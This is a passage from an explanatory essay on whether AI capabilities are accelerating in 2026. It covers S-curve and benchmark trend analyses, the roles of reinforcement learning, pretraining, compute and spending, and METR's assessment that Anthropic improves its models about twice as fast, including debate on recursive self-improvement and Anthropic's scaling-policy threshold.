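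WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch offers two explanations. The speed-up may have missed this kind of work, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Or there may be too little data to detect a change, since only about a year of results comes from before reasoning models. The first explanation would mean the acceleration is narrower than the headline suggests, while the second would make WeirdML weak evidence either way.

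The measures that show progress speeding up mainly cover maths and programming, and two of them include FrontierMath. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, propose a rival account in which progress soon levels off. They suggest that base models, meaning models fresh from their first training on text, improved quickly until larger ones became too expensive. Reasoning then kept the total rising, but it will level off in turn. Their formula is:

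time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training.

A product of S-curves can look exponential. In an invented example, two standard S-curves have midpoints two years apart. Starting two years before the first midpoint, their product grows by factors of 6.0, 4.7, 3.3, 2.2, 1.6 and 1.2 in successive years. The second curve's rise partly offsets the first one's slowdown, so with a few noisy data points the early years could look like steady exponential growth. But the yearly factor always falls, so multiplying plain S-curves can never produce acceleration on a logarithmic scale. The fitted formula can produce it because its reasoning term switches on only when reasoning models arrive.

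Ge and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's results for 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. The base curve's midpoint was 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve's was 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. They also fitted a single S-curve directly to the time horizons, and its midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

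New results contradicted the single S-curve within two months of the paper's publication. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. Two months after this curve's midpoint, GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes on the tasks in the paper's data and 214 minutes on METR's enlarged suite, so the ceiling was unlikely to be much above seven hours on either set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in the month the paper came out. That result was not decisive by itself, because its interval extends down to 5 hours, below that ceiling, but Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours two months later.

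The two-part formula is harder to test because it predicts almost the same horizons as METR's trend until July 2026, but its plateau can be roughly estimated. If GPT-5's 214-minute horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach about 10 hours in June 2026. Reasoning would then be at half its ceiling, so the total horizon could roughly double again to 20 hours, plus any growth left in the base curve. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week is about twice that. This figure is second-hand and comes from a new set of tasks, but the ECI also shows no plateau by September.

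Ge and colleagues claimed only that a plateau was plausible. They tested their curves on the same data they had used to fit them, and they compared squared errors in minutes, which gives most weight to the longest horizons. This put METR's curve at a disadvantage, because METR had fitted it to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues also wrote that a new breakthrough could keep growth going. That makes their general idea almost impossible to refute, since any continued growth could be the start of another S-curve.

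### What changed in 2024?

Timing alone is weak evidence that reasoning models caused the speed-up. Epoch notes that within the same few months, developers increased their use of reinforcement learning, used more computing on each answer, and released models that write out their reasoning. Comparing models that share a base model is more informative. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came only from later stages of training.

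Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, provides figures that support this. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, the prediction error of a base model on text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and does not affect it. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports his comparison of the loss with Anthropic's version of the ECI:

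| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points in 11 months while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a better base model but no reasoning training, and it scored 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. This is good evidence that most of the gain in that period came after pretraining, but we can't tell from it how much came from the training itself and how much from the longer answers that training produced.

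The main objection to crediting reasoning models is that progress seems to have sped up before they were released. Epoch's first analysis dated the change to 8 April 2024, with a 90% range that ended in August. OpenAI did not release o1-preview until 12 September, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, had already set a record in June.

The method partly explains the early date. That analysis used two lines that had to meet, so it could not show a sudden jump. Epoch's later analysis found slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, with the reasoning line starting nearly 5 points above the other in September 2024. If both lines are extended backwards, the gap shrinks by 8 points a year, so they meet about seven and a half months earlier, in late January. A fit that forces the lines to meet will therefore tend to place the bend too early, even if nothing changed until September.

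This does not fully answer the objection, because non-reasoning models also improved by about 11 points a year after April 2024. Developers may have been using reinforcement learning on code before they released models with long visible reasoning. Some people suspected this of Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was unusually good at programming, but Anthropic has not published enough detail to settle the matter. Reasoning training probably explains most of the faster pace, but perhaps not why it began.

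The bend also differs by company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that progress in OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, while Anthropic's slope roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each company had one doubling, at different times, so the industry never reached four times its original pace. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic started using large-scale reinforcement learning later. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI's help with research. But the data for single companies are sparse, and a delayed gain from reinforcement learning would produce much the same bend.

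### How long can reinforcement learning keep growing?

Companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly at first because it used so little of their training compute. The table shows this with invented figures, with pretraining fixed at 100 units.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | ×1.1 |
| 100 | 200 | ×1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | ×5.5 |
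| 10,000 | 10,100 | ×9.2 |

The first two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute together only double total training compute. Frontier training compute now grows fivefold a year, and at that rate the third increase takes about a year and the fourth more than 16 months. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the total. If each tenfold increase brings a similar gain, progress should slow to something like its old pace once reinforcement learning uses a large share of the compute. The years since 2024 would then have brought a large one-off gain.

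Money is one constraint, and the difficulty of scaling up the later stages of training is another. Epoch AI stresses this difficulty in explaining why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The later stages need many experiments, which take longer and cost more on large new models, and good training tasks take time to design and collect. OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic's strength in coding, so it did as much further training as it could on a smaller model.

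Toby Ord, the philosopher who proposed a constant failure rate for AI agents, also thinks much of the recent progress has come from inference scaling, which means letting a model use more computing for each answer. Unlike pretraining, which a company pays for once, inference scaling adds to the cost of every use. If Ord is right, part of the gain depends on spending that can't keep growing so fast, and progress should slow when users will no longer pay for it.

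Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. One of its readers suggests checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than their time horizon. A longer task would also cost more if a person did it, so rising cost is not a problem in itself. If the horizon and the cost of a task at that length both grow eightfold in a year, replacing an hour of human work costs the same as before. Ord's concern applies only if the cost grows more than eightfold.

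Some prices are evidence against a general version of Ord's argument. On ARC-AGI-2, spending per puzzle fell by more than three quarters from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the score more than doubled. But these puzzles are short, so these results don't show what happened to the cost of week-long programming tasks, where agents may use far more tokens.

People who expected reinforcement learning to run short of compute predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but none had shown up in the ECI by September 2026. Training compute may also have more room to grow than they assumed. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations for training, and many used far less. A GPT-5 that continued the growth of earlier GPT models would have needed about 10²⁷. A company with enough chips can therefore still make its training runs much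 larger. Alternatively, progress from reinforcement learning may have begun to slow, but pretraining improved in time to make up for it.

### Pretraining speeds up in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the log-perplexity (the same quantity as the loss) of the company's base models on OpenAI code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models below 0.8. Pachocki credits a model that scored 0.76 with groundbreaking results in mathematics. Its perplexity is 2.1, compared with 2.7 for GPT-3.5.

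Most of the recent fall in pretraining loss happened within months. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, leaving its internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

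Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In OpenAI's case, Ge and colleagues were therefore largely right that base models had stalled by the time they wrote, though they could not have known that the stall was about to end. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the new figures as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining can still improve.

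OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. The forum commenter gw (2026) argues more specifically in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it fixed the problem it could apply two years of research at once and use computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also described GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research, The Decoder reported. gw estimates that five or six months passed between that work and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders think the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for another big run.

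If this is right, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the latest rate, because a catch-up ends once a company has used its backlog of ideas and idle chips. From GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 by November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year. That is almost twice the rate before the bend but a quarter of the rate after it. The loss fell faster between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, by 0.08 in about a year.

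Some of the curve's shape could come from how the loss was measured. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and a new tokenizer can alter the loss without making a model better or worse. But that change came in 2024, so it could distort the flat stretch more easily than the drop in 2026. Ord suspects the shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that it is possible and that OpenAI's test set is small.

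Even if the drop is real, loss falling seven times faster does not mean that capability is growing seven times faster. The loss can't reach zero, because nobody could predict every token of unseen code, and OpenAI does not know the lowest value it can reach. OpenAI expects smaller falls to bring larger gains in ability as models approach that minimum. The results so far don't obviously fit that expectation. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the AECI rose by 10 points. At that ratio, a fall of 0.156 a year should add more than 50 points a year, but the ECI record rose by only about 17 points a year between March and September 2026.

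GPT-4.5 had other improvements over GPT-4o, so some of those 10 points did not come from pretraining, which would make the exchange rate too generous. Reinforcement learning may also have added less in 2026 than in 2025, or OpenAI may not yet have finished training its new base models to reason. In that last case, there would be further gains to come even if pretraining slowed again.

### Better algorithms, more chips and more power

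Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute developers need to reach the same result. If a new method needs a third as much, efficiency has risen threefold. Estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3-fold to 60-fold. Combined with a fivefold yearly increase in compute, these gains are equivalent to using 15 to 300 times as much compute each year with unchanged methods.

Researchers get different estimates partly because they measure different results. The change from GPT-4o to o3 makes almost no difference to OpenAI's loss figures, but it greatly improves scores on a benchmark of hard maths problems, where the older method would need far more compute to catch up, if it could at all. An estimate based on loss will therefore usually be much lower than one that includes reasoning.

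Estimates of progress also depend on whether researchers count better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with many combinations of public training methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses are not comparable when the training texts differ. Better data raised efficiency 12.0-fold over the period, and better models raised it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or only about 1.9-fold a year. A study that held the data fixed would have missed most of this gain.

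Their figure is below the usual range partly because they trained small models, using at most 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 took about 30,000 times as many. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, one design is 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Small experiments would miss most of that benefit. Comparing an old and a new method at today's scale instead overstates the algorithm's contribution, because it includes a gain that only appeared once companies had bought more chips.

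*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or about fivefold a year. Factories were already making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips. The industry can make that switch only once, and Second Thoughts expects some of the advantages behind this growth to run out.

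Chips had already held back pretraining in 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of that year. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would have used around half of them for three months, when OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. He considers it unrealistic to scale up models a hundredfold every two years, because capacity would have to grow tenfold a year. Doing so every three years might be feasible, as it would require nearly fivefold growth a year.

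Even fivefold growth soon becomes very expensive. The cost of training leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $150 billion in four years. Electricity use would also rise steeply. The largest AI data centres of 2026 draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If chips became 49% more energy-efficient each year, matching their recent improvement in computing per dollar, a one-gigawatt site would need about 11 gigawatts after two years to keep up with fivefold growth. Companies can spread a training run over several sites, but they would still need enough power for all of them.

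The effect of a compute shortage on progress depends on the disputed efficiency figure. Suppose growth in compute fell from fivefold to twofold a year. If efficiency tripled each year, combined yearly growth would drop from 15-fold to 6-fold, about a third slower on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency rose 60-fold each year, combined growth would drop from 300-fold to 120-fold, only about a sixth slower. Both estimates probably understate the slowdown, because researchers would have less compute for testing new algorithms and would therefore find fewer improvements.

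## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If this makes research faster, the next model will be better or arrive sooner, and it can then help even more. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems would design their successors without human help. But this loop can also speed up progress while people stay in charge, and there is now some evidence from inside Anthropic that it has. In November 2026 METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and judged that AI was the main cause, though the evidence for the faster pace is better than the evidence for the cause.

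### When the loop fades and when it compounds

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI's effect on its own development as a chain of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. Suppose a 10% better model makes research 10% faster (an elasticity of 1), and 10% faster research makes the next model 5% better than it would have been (an elasticity of 0.5). The product of the two elasticities is 0.5, so a one-off 10% gain in one model adds 5% to the next and 2.5% to the one after, and the effect fades. If the product were 1, every later model would also be 10% better than it would have been. If it were 1.5, the extra gain would grow to 15% in the next model and 22.5% in the one after.

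*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar quantity, the recursive reproduction number. It works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which spreads if each patient infects more than one other person. Better models can raise the number by helping researchers more, but research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out, which lowers it.

In practice, people keep contributing too. Suppose they would add 10 points to each generation of models on their own, and the first generation had no help from AI. Each later generation then gains 10 points plus the product times the previous generation's gain:

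| Product of the elasticities | Generation 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 25 | 47.5 | 81.3 | 131.9 |

With a product of 0.5, the gain levels off near 20 points. The company ends up progressing twice as fast as it would without AI, but it stops accelerating, so a doubled pace doesn't prove that the loop is compounding. A loop can also start to compound before anyone notices. In the second generation, the three gains are 15, 20 and 25 points, and a few points of measurement error could hide the difference.

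The table counts generations, not months. A company that halves the time between models goes through the same sequence twice as fast.

This approach avoids one problem with measuring capability, because the choice of scale changes the individual elasticities but not their product around the loop. If a new scale turned every 10% improvement in a model into a 20% improvement, the first elasticity would halve and the second would double.

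### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and staff numbers, records of spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. Its researchers also held about 15 interviews and met often with two Anthropic staff who specialise in measuring the acceleration of AI R&D.

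According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text, METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is the main result in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it means that Anthropic made about two years of progress at its earlier pace in one year.

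METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This wider range is METR's judgement of how fast the models are really improving on well-specified tasks, while the narrower interval is for the trend in the AECI. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave anything from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

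METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, growth at a steady rate produces a straight line, and compute could bend that line upward only by growing faster. If Anthropic's training compute had been growing fivefold a year, like the frontier's, and were the only source of progress, it would have had to grow 25-fold a year to double the pace of progress. If compute produced only half of the progress and the other half continued as before, it would have had to grow 125-fold a year. METR had compute figures for many kinds of training and would hardly have missed a change of that size.

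Outsiders can't check the figures. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. But it concedes that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

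Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is weak confirmation, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and investors may like rapid progress. But METR's finding is also awkward for Anthropic, because it brings the company closer to a safety threshold it set for itself, and its chief executive had just called for a slower pace.

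### One jump or a steeper line?

Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored far above Anthropic's earlier models. The title of Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* indicates the size of the jump. Looking only at the models Anthropic has released, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old pace.

A larger model could have caused such a jump. Forecasting AI Futures cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models, called Capybara, that are larger than the Opus models. A company can move to a larger tier at any time, but the move raises the scores only once. Later models might then improve at the earlier, slower pace as compute returned to its trend. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the AECI relative to independent tests.

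Scores from later models can help distinguish a single jump from a steeper line. The forum commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent AECI trend in METR's chart at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. Over the four months after a single jump, scores should rise by about 5 points as they return to the earlier rate, compared with almost 10 on the steeper line. That difference is hard to see with one or two models, because the error range for a single score on the public index can be more than 6 points wide, but it becomes clearer with every new model.

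Some of those extra points came from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September's system card (the technical document a company publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 because it added the newer internal models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Each figure estimates the change since 2025, and the later ones use more data, so the increase between them doesn't show that progress sped up further within a few weeks.

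The unreleased models were only slightly ahead of the public ones. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates in METR's chart as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, by dprkay's reading. That lead equals about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. The unreleased models matter mainly because they make the trend after Mythos Preview easier to see.

dprkay found that the new scores also fit well with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a line about 1.6 times as steep as the old one. If the steeper line starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, the ratio rises only to about 1.7. So the slope probably did increase, but some of METR's ratio of 1.9 may come from a one-off move to larger models.

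Without the Mythos models, the Opus line rises by almost 35 points a year, while the Mythos line rises by 27 to 29. These rates can't both continue for long, because the smaller Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suspects that Anthropic is partly training Opus models on the outputs of Mythos models, a method called distillation. This lets a smaller model catch up quickly, but only until it gets close to the larger one. The evidence is not strong, because the lines are fitted to a handful of points from someone else's chart, and dprkay also allows that the apparent bend could be noise.

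### Was Anthropic catching up?

A speed-up ratio can be high because the recent pace is fast or because the earlier pace was slow. If Anthropic's models had improved by 20 points a year before October 2025 instead of 15, the same recent scores would give a speed-up of about 1.45 instead of 1.9.

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the difference, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

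Epoch AI dates the 2024 speed-up in the public index to April, so METR's baseline, which starts in March 2024, falls almost entirely in the faster period. For the industry as a whole, a doubling from that baseline would be a second acceleration, so the baseline seems to favour the sceptics' case. But if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic expanded reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, this was Anthropic's first acceleration, and the company could adopt methods that others had already shown to work.

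The jump at Mythos Preview also looks smaller next to other companies' models. Ramez Naam converted Mythos Preview's score to the public scale, where it appears to be roughly on trend. The model could therefore be a large jump for Anthropic without being unusual for frontier models.

Catching up can't explain all of the speedup, though. A company that copies proven methods should slow down once it matches its rivals, and Claude Fable 5 took the lead on the public index in June 2026. Yet Anthropic's next internal models, finished between July and October, still seem to follow the steeper line. Rivals may have had better unreleased models, but Anthropic could not easily have copied models it couldn't see. The catch-up explanation is therefore strongest for late 2025 and gets weaker through 2026.

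### Did more spending buy the gain?

Higher spending could also explain faster progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and points out that revenue pays for more compute. A company with that much new money can hire more researchers, run more experiments and buy more training data, so its progress might speed up even if its AI models didn't help with the work.

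METR's finding on training compute answers only part of this objection. Besides the chips used for training runs, researchers need chips for experiments and for running AI agents. Staff numbers can also matter. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor. METR had data on staff numbers and spending on agents, but the public can't see how much weight it gave them.

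If Anthropic's revenue and spending had been growing tenfold a year all along, that growth could explain why progress was fast, but not why it became faster in October 2025. Spending could still explain the speedup if Anthropic moved more of its money into research at that point, or if extra spending began to produce more progress.

That last possibility makes the two explanations overlap. Suppose a company triples its spending on agents and its researchers finish their experiments twice as fast. METR would presumably count this as acceleration from AI, while an economist might call it a return on higher spending. Both descriptions are correct, but growth that depends on higher spending has a limit. dprkay notes that token use by OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile doubled in about five weeks in the summer of 2026, to $7,500 a day. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, three more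 doublings would bring it to $6,000 a day. After that, AI's help to researchers can keep growing only if tokens get cheaper or the models do more with each one.

### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but describes this figure as very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, an 80% share would mean that without AI it would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before.

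The timing makes it harder to attribute a larger share of the speed-up to AI. The faster trend line starts in October 2025, six months before Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, and new models take time to affect research. People have to learn to use them, and the improvements they make possible only show up after the next training run. METR therefore thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. One Anthropic researcher told METR they favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation from the public version.

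AI is a more plausible cause of the pace in autumn 2026, since people inside the company were by then using far better models and METR found that interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling. But this is an argument by elimination, because AI is the largest candidate left after finding that training compute did not grow faster and METR judging that other causes explain less. A direct test would take AI away from some research teams for several months and compare their results with those of other teams, but a company racing its rivals is unlikely to do that.

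People still direct the work. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish read METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic publishes several other figures that suggest much more than a doubling. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reports that its engineers each contributed about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in earlier years. It adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Tom's Hardware gives further figures from the same publication:

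- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and tools.
- On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.
- In a test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

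Nobody outside Anthropic has audited these figures. Even if they are right, they don't measure the speed of research. A 52-fold gain on one piece of test code doesn't make a real training run 52 times cheaper, since engineers have usually already optimised the code used in real runs.

In September 2026 Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in Claude's ratings of its own role would affect the result.

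Extrapolating the index is risky. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 51% in February 2027 and 76% in August. If it follows the S-curve used for benchmark scores, it reaches about 92% by February. Both projections are based on the same two data points, and neither accounts for the possibility that the remaining work is harder to hand over.

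### Why a 12-fold estimate can fit a twofold speed-up

The largest estimates come from Anthropic's staff. In the spring, they estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. The Indian Express reports that by October, users of the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

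Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the spring estimate, taken literally, means Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having employees who worked four times as fast without AI, including when meeting, thinking and writing. The author thought this very unlikely.

METR was sceptical of such surveys well before its own assessment. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and to how Anthropic had framed it. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. The October figures came from quick, informal polls on the messaging service Slack, and METR calls them very weak evidence.

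Even if the answers are accurate, overall progress would not speed up by the same factor. Suppose half of a research project is coding and the other half is waiting for experiments to finish and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of the original time, so it is about 1.8 times as fast. Researchers may also use AI for work that otherwise wouldn't have been worth the effort. They then produce much more, but the extra work is less valuable. Personal output could therefore rise 12-fold while the company's pace only doubles.

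### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Whether the pace has doubled matters for Anthropic's safety rules as well as for forecasts. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must take stronger precautions, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from compute or other inputs.

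In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this, partly because its most concrete tests were saturating. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less reassuring. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under 2 times. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

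A difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought the public version understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

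Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reads the November findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed the dramatic-acceleration threshold. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The policy leaves room for disagreement because it compares the present pace with the fastest sustained earlier rate, whereas METR's baseline is a 19-month average. If Anthropic had a faster stretch before AI contributed much, the required pace would be higher. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 also extends both below and above 2. On 5 November McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

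### Can the loop sustain itself?

A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues in September 2026 found that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, although they seemed to be getting stronger. METR's later estimates are compatible with this. If Anthropic progresses at 2.0 times its old pace with AI and would manage 1.2 times without it, AI multiplies the pace by about 1.67. In the simple model above, the long-run multiplier is 1 / (1 − product), so a multiplier of 1.67 corresponds to a product of 0.4. The ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, give products of about 0.2 and 0.7, which are also below 1.

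This calculation assumes that the pace has already settled, which may be wrong. With a product of 1, the pace also doubles in the second generation, but then keeps rising. A single measurement of a doubled pace can't show whether the loop is about to level off or just getting started, but measurements of later generations can. With a product of 0.5, the next two models would bring gains only slightly larger than the last ones, while a product of 1 would soon take the pace to three and then four times its old level.

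The product may not stay constant either. If models begin to run experiments on their own, a given improvement could speed up research more than it does now. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and it warns of a significant risk that progress could become even faster. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, so it has little confidence in this assessment. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but the available data can't yet confirm that it compounds.

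The loop could also be stronger in some areas than in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising benchmarks for AI research, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. AI could improve rapidly at the narrow tasks but more slowly at other work.

The AECI would not show such a split, because it mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration for this reason. It says it may also have underestimated the acceleration, because growth in the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world impact.

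## Does real work show the same speed-up?

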